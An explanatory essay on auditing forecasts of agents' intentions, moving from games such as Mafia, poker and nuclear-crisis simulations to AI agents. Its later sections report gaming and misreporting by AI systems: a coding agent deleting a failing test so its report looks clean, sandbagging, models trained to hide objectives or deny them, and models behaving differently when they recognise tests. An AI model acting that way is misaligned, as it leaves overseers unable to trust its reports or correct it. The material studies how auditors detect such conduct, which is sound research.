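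Knowing the program's probability removes most of the noise from the scoring. Suppose the program will choose the left-hand place with 70% probability, and a forecaster says 60%. An auditor who knows the program's probability can see the error immediately. An auditor who saw only the program's choices would need about 660 such rounds for an 80% chance of detecting that 60% was a worse forecast than 70%.

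GPT-5.4 made good use of correct information about the program it played against. Xie and colleagues had the model forecast the program's move and choose its own on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the better place 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the program's belief, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the true belief. The true belief also reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from the wrong rounds didn't help in the same way, so the improvement came from the content of the belief and not just from having a number in the prompt.

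Working out the belief was much harder. In another 24 matches, GPT-5.4 saw only the history of moves and had to report what the program believed. Its root-mean-square error was about 16 percentage points, whereas answering 50% every time would have given about 11. A separate predictor trained on this game forecast the program's moves from the same histories with about a third of GPT-5.4's squared error. The histories therefore contained useful evidence that GPT-5.4 did not use, although the predictor had the advantage of practice.

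Better play didn't mean better belief reports either. Xie and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. Against the most sophisticated program in its training, its average result as seeker over 50 rounds improved from −13.5 points to +2.3. Another version, also trained on the opponent's strategy and next move, played better too. But when asked what the opponent believed, it had a mean squared error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 from always answering 50%.

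This can happen because the best move depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A seeker who thinks left is 51% likely should look left, and so should one who thinks it is 99% likely. If the true probability is 55%, both choose correctly, but the second is far too confident. Winning this game is therefore almost no evidence of calibration. The game has only two options and the samples are small, but the same problem arises wherever a decision depends on a single threshold, as when a filter blocks every user rated more than 50% likely to intend harm.

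### Roles in Mafia and moves in a nuclear crisis

In the party game Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to expel. When software runs the game, it assigns each player a role, which determines what that player is trying to do. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a system that questions language models during such games. After every public message, the system copies each model's conversation and asks questions in the copy, so the questions and answers never enter the conversation that the model uses to play.

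In 30 games played in Russian by a DeepSeek model, players outside the Mafia made 722 guesses about roles with at least 80% confidence. Their average confidence was 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the guesses were right. In the opening round, however, about 92% of the models' answers were "unknown". GPT-4o-mini did worse in a separate set of games, with an average confidence of 86.5% and an accuracy of 49.0%.

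These figures may exaggerate how badly the models judged who was hostile, because mistaking the doctor for an ordinary villager counts as an error even though neither is in the Mafia. The 722 guesses came from only 22 games, so they weren't independent.

The models also overestimated how often others suspected them. Karpov and colleagues compared 5,301 predictions of what another player thought with what that player reported at the same moment. The models predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the players reported it only 420 times.

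The votes in these games usually matched the forecasts, whereas many of the chess captures did not. The models voted for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 cases (86%), compared with the 23.5% expected from random voting. The forecasts therefore seem to reflect something that guided the models' play, so an auditor can take the overconfidence in them more seriously.

The reports weren't always stable, however. When the researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 47% of the pairs of answers named different top suspects. Most of the disagreement was in the introductions, when players had little evidence, and the answers all agreed at the two voting moments. Asking the questions had no clear effect on play. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questions and 89 of 120 without, but a sample of this size can't rule out a difference of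 15 percentage points.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a setting closer to intelligence work. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model forecast its rival's next action from a list of 30 and stated high, medium or low confidence. It then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing.

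Each action had a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Payne used these numbers to measure the forecasts' errors:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average error | Average of actual minus forecast | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
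| Gemini 3 Flash | About 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its rivals showed, and Gemini expected less. Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, but when it did underestimate a rival, it was by 172 points on average. (Payne's appendix gives these as results for the whole tournament, while the main text gives the same average errors for the games without deadlines.)

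The 50-point margin for accuracy is loose for conventional war and strict for nuclear war. Artillery exchanges and limited air strikes score 60, and an all-out conventional war with general mobilisation scores 100, so a model that predicts limited strikes counts as accurate even if all-out war follows. Threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning are 100 points apart, so a model that predicts one when the other happens counts as inaccurate, although a government might respond to both in the same way.

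The simulation also records intentions separately from events, because a nuclear-level action could escalate by accident. In one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort (100). GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign (725), which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war (1,000). Gemini's forecast was 625 points below what GPT-5.2 intended and 900 points below what happened. Accidents affected 46 turns in the tournament, so an auditor needs to decide which record to compare forecasts with.

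None of these figures measures calibration, because Payne doesn't report accuracy separately for high, medium and low confidence. The full results are public, so another researcher could check whether the high-confidence forecasts were right more often. That would test discrimination, but a calibration test would also need an agreed probability for each confidence level.

Newer models have superseded Qwen2.5 and all the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models tested in these studies. The exact error rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, which may be much better calibrated, but the tests are easy to repeat.

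### When the opponent adapts

GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns before its nuclear attack on Gemini, so its earlier turns were a poor guide to its last one. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 habitually did less than it threatened, and expected it to stop short of nuclear weapons again. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built this reputation on purpose. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action scored 78 points and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, its average was 200 points and it won six out of eight, though those scenarios also had different stakes.

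Poker researchers have studied the danger of relying on a record like this for almost two decades. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modeled opponents in two-player Texas hold'em by counting what a program did in each situation, typically over five million hands. They then computed the strategy that would win the most if the model was right. The strategy for beating a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a bet per hand against it. But it lost to all seven other programs they tried, by between 305 and 701 thousandths of a bet per hand, compared with the 750 a player loses by folding every hand.

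A cautious player can instead use an equilibrium strategy, which limits its losses against any opponent. The equilibrium strategy in this experiment didn't lose to any of the programs, but it won only 93 thousandths of a bet per hand from A60. Johanson and colleagues wanted a compromise that would exploit a predictable opponent without losing badly if the opponent played differently than expected.

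Hide-and-seek shows how the method works. Suppose the seeker gains a point for finding the hider and loses one for missing, and the hider has gone left in 70% of past rounds. A seeker who trusts this record completely will always look left and, if the hider keeps to the pattern, gain an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round. If the hider notices and always goes right, the seeker will lose a point every round. A seeker who chooses either side with equal probability breaks even on average, whatever the hider does.

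Now suppose there is a probability p that the hider will stick to the old pattern, and otherwise the hider knows the seeker's strategy and plays to beat it. Always looking left gains an average of

0.4p − (1 − p)

points per round, which is positive only if p is above 1/1.4, or about 71%. Below that, the seeker does better to choose at random.

A restricted Nash response solves the same problem in larger games. The player finds the best strategy against an opponent who must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise respond freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the free opponent as rational and aware of what the player believes. When p = 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and when p = 1, it is a strategy that trusts the model completely. Poker allows many strategies between these two, and Johanson and colleagues found that trusting the model a little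 less than completely made their player much harder to exploit while only slightly reducing its winnings.

Using a single value of p means trusting every part of the model equally, which Johanson and Bowling (2009) show to be a mistake in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. When they had observed an opponent for fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made their player easier to exploit and also reduced its winnings against that opponent. In situations they had never observed, the model's default prediction was that the opponent would match the bet. Even a million games of the opponent playing itself were useless, because it never reached many of the situations that a different player would force on it.

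Their solution, a data-biased response, sets the level of trust separately for each situation, according to how much evidence there is about it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) continues this work with restricted responses scheduled by confidence. The same principle applies to intention forecasts. If a system has data on thousands of a state's routine exercises but none on its decisions in a crisis with a deadline, its forecasts about such a crisis deserve much less trust than its forecasts about exercises.

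More data about past play can't settle how much to trust the model if the opponent may be playing deceptively. In the hide-and-seek example, the 70% could be perfectly calibrated over thousands of rounds. But p is the probability that the hider will keep playing the same way, and those rounds can't establish it because a hider preparing a trap would have produced the same record. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who plays one way at first and then exploits the model formed from that play. It also notes that a slightly inaccurate model does a player little harm. Deception is dangerous because it can make the model very wrong at a moment the opponent chooses.

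An opponent can time its attacks to do the most damage without harming the forecaster's overall calibration. Suppose a system forecasts a 90% chance of restraint on each of 100 turns, and its rival attacks on exactly ten of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but if the rival chose the ten turns on which an attack would do the most damage, the system expected restraint on all ten and was wrong each time. An auditor should therefore score the high-stakes turns separately, as long as someone can identify them in advance, for example from a known deadline, because choosing them after the attacks would make any forecaster look bad.

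A hider that wants only to conceal its plans can choose at random. If it goes left half the time with no pattern, the seeker's best possible forecast is 50% in every round. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A more confident seeker either has found a pattern the hider failed to remove or is overconfident. Comparing its forecasts with the outcomes of enough new rounds will show which.

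### From games to the world

There is very little evidence that calibration in games predicts calibration elsewhere. Joshi says that nothing in the chess study shows its scores predict performance on any real task. Flash-Lite was badly overconfident both in the chess study and on the benchmark that ranked it last out of 15 models, which hints that the chess scores might be predictive, but one model can't establish a general relationship.

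Skill at modelling opponents doesn't always transfer, even within a game. After training on good moves in hide-and-seek, Qwen2.5-7B scored +1.9 as seeker against GPT-5.4, which it hadn't faced before, but −14.7 as hider. In poker, Johanson and colleagues tested two programs that differed only in how long a computer had run the same calculation. A strategy designed to beat the first program won 75 thousandths of a bet per hand against the second, while a strategy designed to beat the second won 106 thousandths.

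A test that leaves out the interaction can also mislead. Flash-Lite gave usable answers for 89% of isolated chess positions but on only 61% of turns in real games.

Good calibration is also easier to achieve in games than in the real world. The rules of a game list every possible action or role, whereas an analyst may fail to list a state's real goal. The designer sets how many players are hostile, while nobody knows what share of a chatbot's users are planning a crime. A good score in a game is therefore weak evidence of good calibration outside it. A bad score is more informative, especially if the system, like Flash-Lite, had what it needed to recognise its own ignorance. Even then, the cause may be an unfamiliar game rather than a general weakness in judging intentions.

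Richer games could narrow the gap. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy. Each player keeps a private strategic diary in addition to sending messages and giving orders. An auditor could ask one player to forecast a rival's orders, score the forecasts against the actual orders, and then check the rival's diary for plans it made but abandoned. A diary entry is only the model's own account of its plans, though, so it is weaker evidence than a logged choice.

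The direct test of transfer would measure the calibration of twenty or more systems in several games and compare it with their calibration on dated public decisions, such as UN votes. None of the four studies from 2026 included this comparison. If the systems that were overconfident in games were also overconfident about the votes, auditors could use games to screen new systems before the slower evidence from public decisions arrived. The comparison would need to include systems that do well in the games, because users are unlikely to rely on a forecaster that is right about one capture in 62.

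## When the predicted agent is itself an AI

Predictions about AI agents are much easier to audit than predictions about people. An auditor can't rerun a human decision, but can often save an AI agent's conversation and files at some moment and run the same model from there as many times as the budget allows. Investigators can also train an objective into a model, so that they know the right answer in advance, and they can examine the model's internal activity. However, the results don't always carry over to the cases that matter most.

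### Running the same moment again

Suppose a monitoring model gives a 50% chance that the coding agent with the failing test will delete the test instead of fixing the code. An auditor could learn very little from a single run about whether 50% was right. But if the auditor runs the agent 200 times from the same saved state and it deletes the test in 60 of the runs, the estimated frequency is 30%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, so 50% was too high for this agent in this situation.

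The monitor could still be well calibrated. If it sees only part of the log, it might also predict 50% for a second situation that it can't distinguish from the first, where the agent deletes the test 70% of the time. Its predictions would then be right on average. The auditor still needs many different situations to measure calibration, but reruns give a fairly precise frequency for each one.

The auditor also has to choose when to save the agent's state. If the auditor saves it before the agent has thought about the failing test, the 30% is the chance that the agent will come to intend the deletion and carry it out. If the auditor saves it just after the agent has written that it will remove the test, the agent may delete the test in nearly every run. A forecast that the agent "intends to delete the test" could refer to either moment.

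### Testing what an action is for

Counting deletions doesn't show why the agent deletes the test. It may want a clean report, or it may think the test is out of date. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that separates such cases. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In symbols, the agent does *a* in order to cause outcome *o* if there is an alternative *a′* such that

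expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with *o* guaranteed.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

This is narrower than Bratman's notion of intention, because it concerns the purpose of an action rather than a commitment to act later. But it leads to a practical test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. The auditor makes the outcome happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent still acts the same way. Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. When experimenters put the coin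 in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin within reach.

The auditor could exclude the failing test from the final report and tell the coding agent so. Suppose the agent then deletes the test in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%, instead of 30%. That drop of 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, is good evidence that most of the original deletions were meant to make the report look clean. The auditor can use this result as an outcome label for a forecast about the agent's motive.

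The test can give the wrong result if the message changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In the coding example, the auditor could run a third group of 200 in which the message says the report *will* include the test. If deletions fell there too, the agent would probably be reacting to the mention of the report.

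An agent may also have several reasons for an action. Someone who gives to charity to help others, impress friends and reduce their taxes might still give if they were going to get the tax benefit anyway. So the auditor would have to guarantee several outcomes at once, and Ward and colleagues admit that checking every combination is infeasible.

The behavioural test provably agrees with the definition if the agent would act optimally under every such change and switches behaviour only when it gains by doing so. This is a strong version of the rationality assumption that observers of people also need. Without it, the test would attribute intentions even to a thermostat, since a thermostat turns the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway.

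### Audits with planted objectives

The other way to get a label is to plant the objective. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The result does not measure false alarms, because no team was given a model without a hidden objective. It also counts successes without scoring the teams' confidence.

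Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of audit repeatable in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each of the 56 models and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

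The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which made the model continue a variety of texts outside the chat format. How the model was trained mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models, so a current model might do better.

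AuditBench does not score the investigator's confidence or penalise wrong guesses. To test calibration, researchers would have to ask the investigator for a probability with each guess. With 56 models, 16 audits of each model and ten guesses per audit, each tool would yield 8,960 probabilities. If at most one of the ten guesses can be right, a calibrated investigator using the best tool should give probabilities that add up to 58% per audit on average, or 5.8% per guess. The sample would still be less informative than its size suggests, because all the guesses concern the same 14 behaviours.

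Some labels would also be wrong because the researchers didn't remove the quirks Llama already had. An investigator might correctly identify one of those and have it marked as a mistake. The benchmark would also need models that aren't hiding anything. Without them, an investigator that accuses every model of hiding something would always be right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included innocent models and recorded the investigators' probabilities. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two performed worse than they could unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were innocent, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the models, and then another 80 during which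 they could also train them. The table gives the investigators' overall probability that each model was sandbagging and the Brier scores calculated from those probabilities.

| Model | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.63 | 0.45 |

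A 50% estimate for every model would have scored 0.25. After the first phase, the investigators were confident that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model fit to deploy. They were most suspicious of Yew, a copy of a small, innocent model they already had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected a more capable model, so they took Yew's weakness as a sign that it was hiding something.

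These scores probably exaggerate the investigators' overconfidence. To win, a team had to give at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each innocent model, so a team that was 70% sure had no reason to say so. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably distorted the numbers, and the two probabilities of 49%, just under the limit for innocent models, also suggest that it did. Using the Brier score would remove the incentive to misreport. An investigator who assigns probability q to a model being sandbagging, but reports p, expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

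Five models are far too few to measure calibration, since detecting the 10-point error in the earlier example took about 85 forecasts. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of recorded probabilities, from 104 human audits of AI safety research, some of it deliberately sabotaged. The paper reports an AUROC of only 0.59. By its calculation, if 1% of such research were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' accusations would be correct.

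Access to a model's internal activity should help, especially when the model lies about itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, on eight models that had learned to deny their hidden goals. One of these models answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a deception probe correctly flagged Cedar, but probes also reacted to the innocent Baobab's double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or altering internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting methods. A probe's raw score isn't a probability, so an auditor would have to convert it into one using models whose objectives are known.

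### Models that forecast themselves and one another

Models may predict their own behavior poorly, so asking a model what it will do may not replace testing it, even though asking would take much less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models, counting a few twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They measured how often each model did things like lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objected, and asked it to predict those rates in different situations. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give up a correct answer, whatever the subject.

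Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. It was higher, at 0.28, when the researchers instead asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, and 0.35 when they used the average of the other models' predictions about themselves. The models' answers seem to reflect a general picture of AI assistants, probably learned from text about such assistants, and little information about their own tendencies. The average of the other models' actual behavior was the best predictor, at 0.53.

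A correlation shows only discrimination, which is whether a model can tell which situations are riskier for it. Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether the predicted rates were too high or too low. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would do better to ask it about AI agents in general.

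Models aren't necessarily good at predicting each other. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a record of another model's behaviour, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with what that model did in new situations. The other model's predictions of its own behaviour, based on the same record, had a correlation of only 0.19, so having produced the behaviour gave it no advantage.

Training can improve a model's forecasts of its own failure at a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation and state at every step its confidence that the attempt would succeed. The model's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. Hathidara then trained four versions of the agent with a reward based on the Brier score, and expected calibration error fell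 from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara points out. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, but predicting 5.7% at every step would also have scored about 0.054. Discrimination improved too, but less. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because the agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail. They got no better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, though a similar experiment in a second simulation found some improvement early in each attempt.

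An auditor could mistake an agent's knowledge of the tasks for self-knowledge. Comparing the agent's stated confidence with a simple baseline helps prevent this. Lin and colleagues made this comparison for four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. They also found that pooling all the steps can hide overconfidence that appears late in a task.

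### Why results from tests may not carry over

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, whereas an objective that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues think planted behaviour could be either easier or harder to detect. Their sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than real ones because the researchers trained the behaviour in directly, while a model that worked out its own strategy might reveal it in its written reasoning.

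Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that how an objective is planted can affect the result even when the behaviour is the same. They took 80 published models that followed hidden decision rules and retrained them from the same starting point by a different method. The published models had lost some of their general ability, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original model's. The retrained models had much less of this damage. One tool, which reads off the words that a model's intermediate layers favour, tended to improve most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. Damage from planting can therefore make an objective harder to find, at least with that tool.

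Differences in difficulty between types of model affect calibration as well as success rates. Suppose an investigator is right about 51% of the easiest AuditBench models and learns to state 51% confidence. If it states the same confidence on the hardest type, where it is right 22% of the time, it will be overconfident by 29 points. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring objective would resemble.

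Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 70% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show a rate of 0.6%, and a forecaster calibrated on them will underestimate the real rate more than threefold. Rerunning the tests would only measure the 0.6% more precisely. Blandfort and Pawar found that several leading models hardly ever misbehaved in some of their tests, and say they can't rule out that the models noticed they were being tested.

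Even if models never recognised tests, serious misconduct would be hard to measure because it is rare. If an agent behaves well in all 200 reruns, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 1.5%, because an agent with that rate would have a clean record about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. At that rate, an agent that handled ten million tasks would still misbehave about 100 times.

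*Risk Report* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have an undetected, severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four lines of evidence and judges that each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share the same flaw. If a model recognised tests, that could undermine more than one of them, and the report acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

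*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's wider conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

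A low risk of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about what the models intend. The risk is 0.1% if there is a 10% chance that they have a harmful intention and a 1% chance that they could carry it out. It is also about 0.1% if there is a 0.1% chance that they have the intention but they would almost certainly succeed. The difference would matter once the models became more capable.

The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose they had started with a 10% probability that a model was seriously misaligned, and their methods never raised false alarms. If the methods would catch 90% of misaligned models, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, the probability would still be about 7% (0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9)). The obvious way to estimate the detection rate is to test the methods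 on models with planted objectives, but in AuditBench the rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models.

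## Checks that need no observed outcome

An auditor can find some faults in a system's forecasts without knowing what the other agents intended. The auditor can check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether it revises them sensibly, and how well they match other forecasters' probabilities. These checks are useful when the system predicts a foreign government's intentions, because the auditor can't rerun a cabinet meeting or plant an objective in the government, and may never find out what the ministers intended.

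### Probabilities that have to fit together

Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that the state has decided to attack its neighbour. In a separate conversation, it gives a 45% chance that the state has not decided to attack. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 115%.

If the system bought a $1 bet on each claim at its own prices, it would pay $1.15 and get back $1 whatever the truth was. Economists call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are inconsistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that forecasts that pass a search for Dutch books will therefore pass every other test of consistency.

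Incoherent forecasts also leave room for a guaranteed improvement. If the system said 62.5% and 37.5% instead, the sum of its two squared errors would be 0.011 lower, whichever claim was true. That improvement is small, since the errors would still add up to 0.78 if the state hadn't decided to attack.

The auditor can apply the limit of 100% only to intentions that exclude each other, such as different answers to what the main purpose of a military exercise was. Leaders who hold an exercise may want both to intimidate a neighbour and to reassure their own public, so a system that gives each aim 60% hasn't contradicted itself. The probabilities of "has decided to attack" and "has decided not to attack" can add up to less than 100%, because both claims are false of a government that is still undecided.

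Coherence checks can also test whether a system's probability for an intention fits its probabilities for events. The analysts in the running example put the chance of an attack at 80% after a decision, 10% otherwise and 59% overall. A system that gave the same three numbers but put the chance of a decision at 90% would be incoherent, because its numbers imply a 73% chance of an attack overall. The two groups of analysts who reached 59% in different ways were both coherent, so the check can't show which was right about the decision.

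Incoherence proves miscalibration if the probabilities for opposite claims add up to more than 100% on average, or to less. Exactly one claim in each opposite pair is true, so a calibrated forecaster's probabilities across all the pairs must average 50%. Friedman's officials gave answers to opposite questions that added up to 110%, an average of 55%, which shows they were miscalibrated without anyone having to look up the facts.

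If the errors cancel out, the forecasts may still be calibrated. Suppose a system gives every state a 70% chance of having decided to attack, and 70% of them have. When asked for the chance that each state hasn't decided, it gives 45% for half of the states and 15% for the rest, and these match the actual shares in each group. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, although no pair adds up to 100%. The system's fault is that its first answers leave out information that its second answers contain.

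### Does incoherence predict bad forecasts?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten kinds of check to test forecasters built on eight language models. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, then compared it with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions with known answers. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

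| Check | Requirement | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

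On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the simplest check, negation, tended to be less accurate. The expected-evidence check, which links a decision to an attack in the example above, barely predicted accuracy. The conditional check was a much better predictor, but there were few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

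Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy among 15 newer models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 logically related claims about a stock's next daily return, each in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against these probabilities ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the outcomes in training. The same test works on questions whose outcomes aren't known yet, and they also used it on returns two, five and ten years ahead.

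Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Its incoherence almost disappeared when it got all 14 questions at once. Answering related questions together may also be why most models did very well on the consistency checks in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared the probabilities they assigned to the possible outcomes of the same event. If users will ask about a state's intentions one question at a time, the auditor should do the same.

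A developer can also remove incoherence without making the forecasts much better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several repairs on forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system with access to news. Two repairs eliminated every measured violation. One moved the forecasts to a nearby coherent set, which improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The other had a language model reconcile them without special training, which made the score 4.0% worse. The best method trained a model to repair the forecasts using the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers. It left some incoherence but improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without access to the reasoning. Paleka and colleagues had also found that making a forecaster pass one check didn't reliably improve its accuracy, or even its performance on other checks. A correlation between coherence and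 accuracy among today's models is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a model optimised for coherence.

None of these experiments looked at intentions separately.

### How much a forecast should move

A rational forecaster's current probability equals the probability it expects to give next, on average. This is called the martingale property, and it means that a forecaster who expects to be more confident next week should be more confident now. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that the state had decided to attack by 1 April, and a satellite report due tomorrow will either raise this to 90% or lower it to 40%. The system must think there is a 60% chance that the report will raise it, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

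The claim has to stay the same throughout. "The state has decided to attack" is a different claim in May than in April, so a rational system's probability for it can rise predictably. Adding the date to the claim avoids this.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this property. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a single change from p to p′,

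movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

Since p′ equals p on average, the right-hand side averages to zero. A rational forecaster's expected movement therefore equals its expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence and even if no one learns the outcome.

Suppose a forecast starts at 0.5 and moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.8, changing five times. Each change adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the total movement, which comes to 0.45. The initial uncertainty was only 0.25, which is the most that learning the answer could remove. If movement averages 0.45 over many such questions, the forecaster overreacts to new evidence or gives too little weight to prior information.

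A single question would show very little, because a rational forecaster sometimes receives a run of conflicting evidence. If that question started at 50%, an auditor would need movement of more than 2.07, or about 23 swings of 0.3, to reject rationality with 95% confidence under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds.

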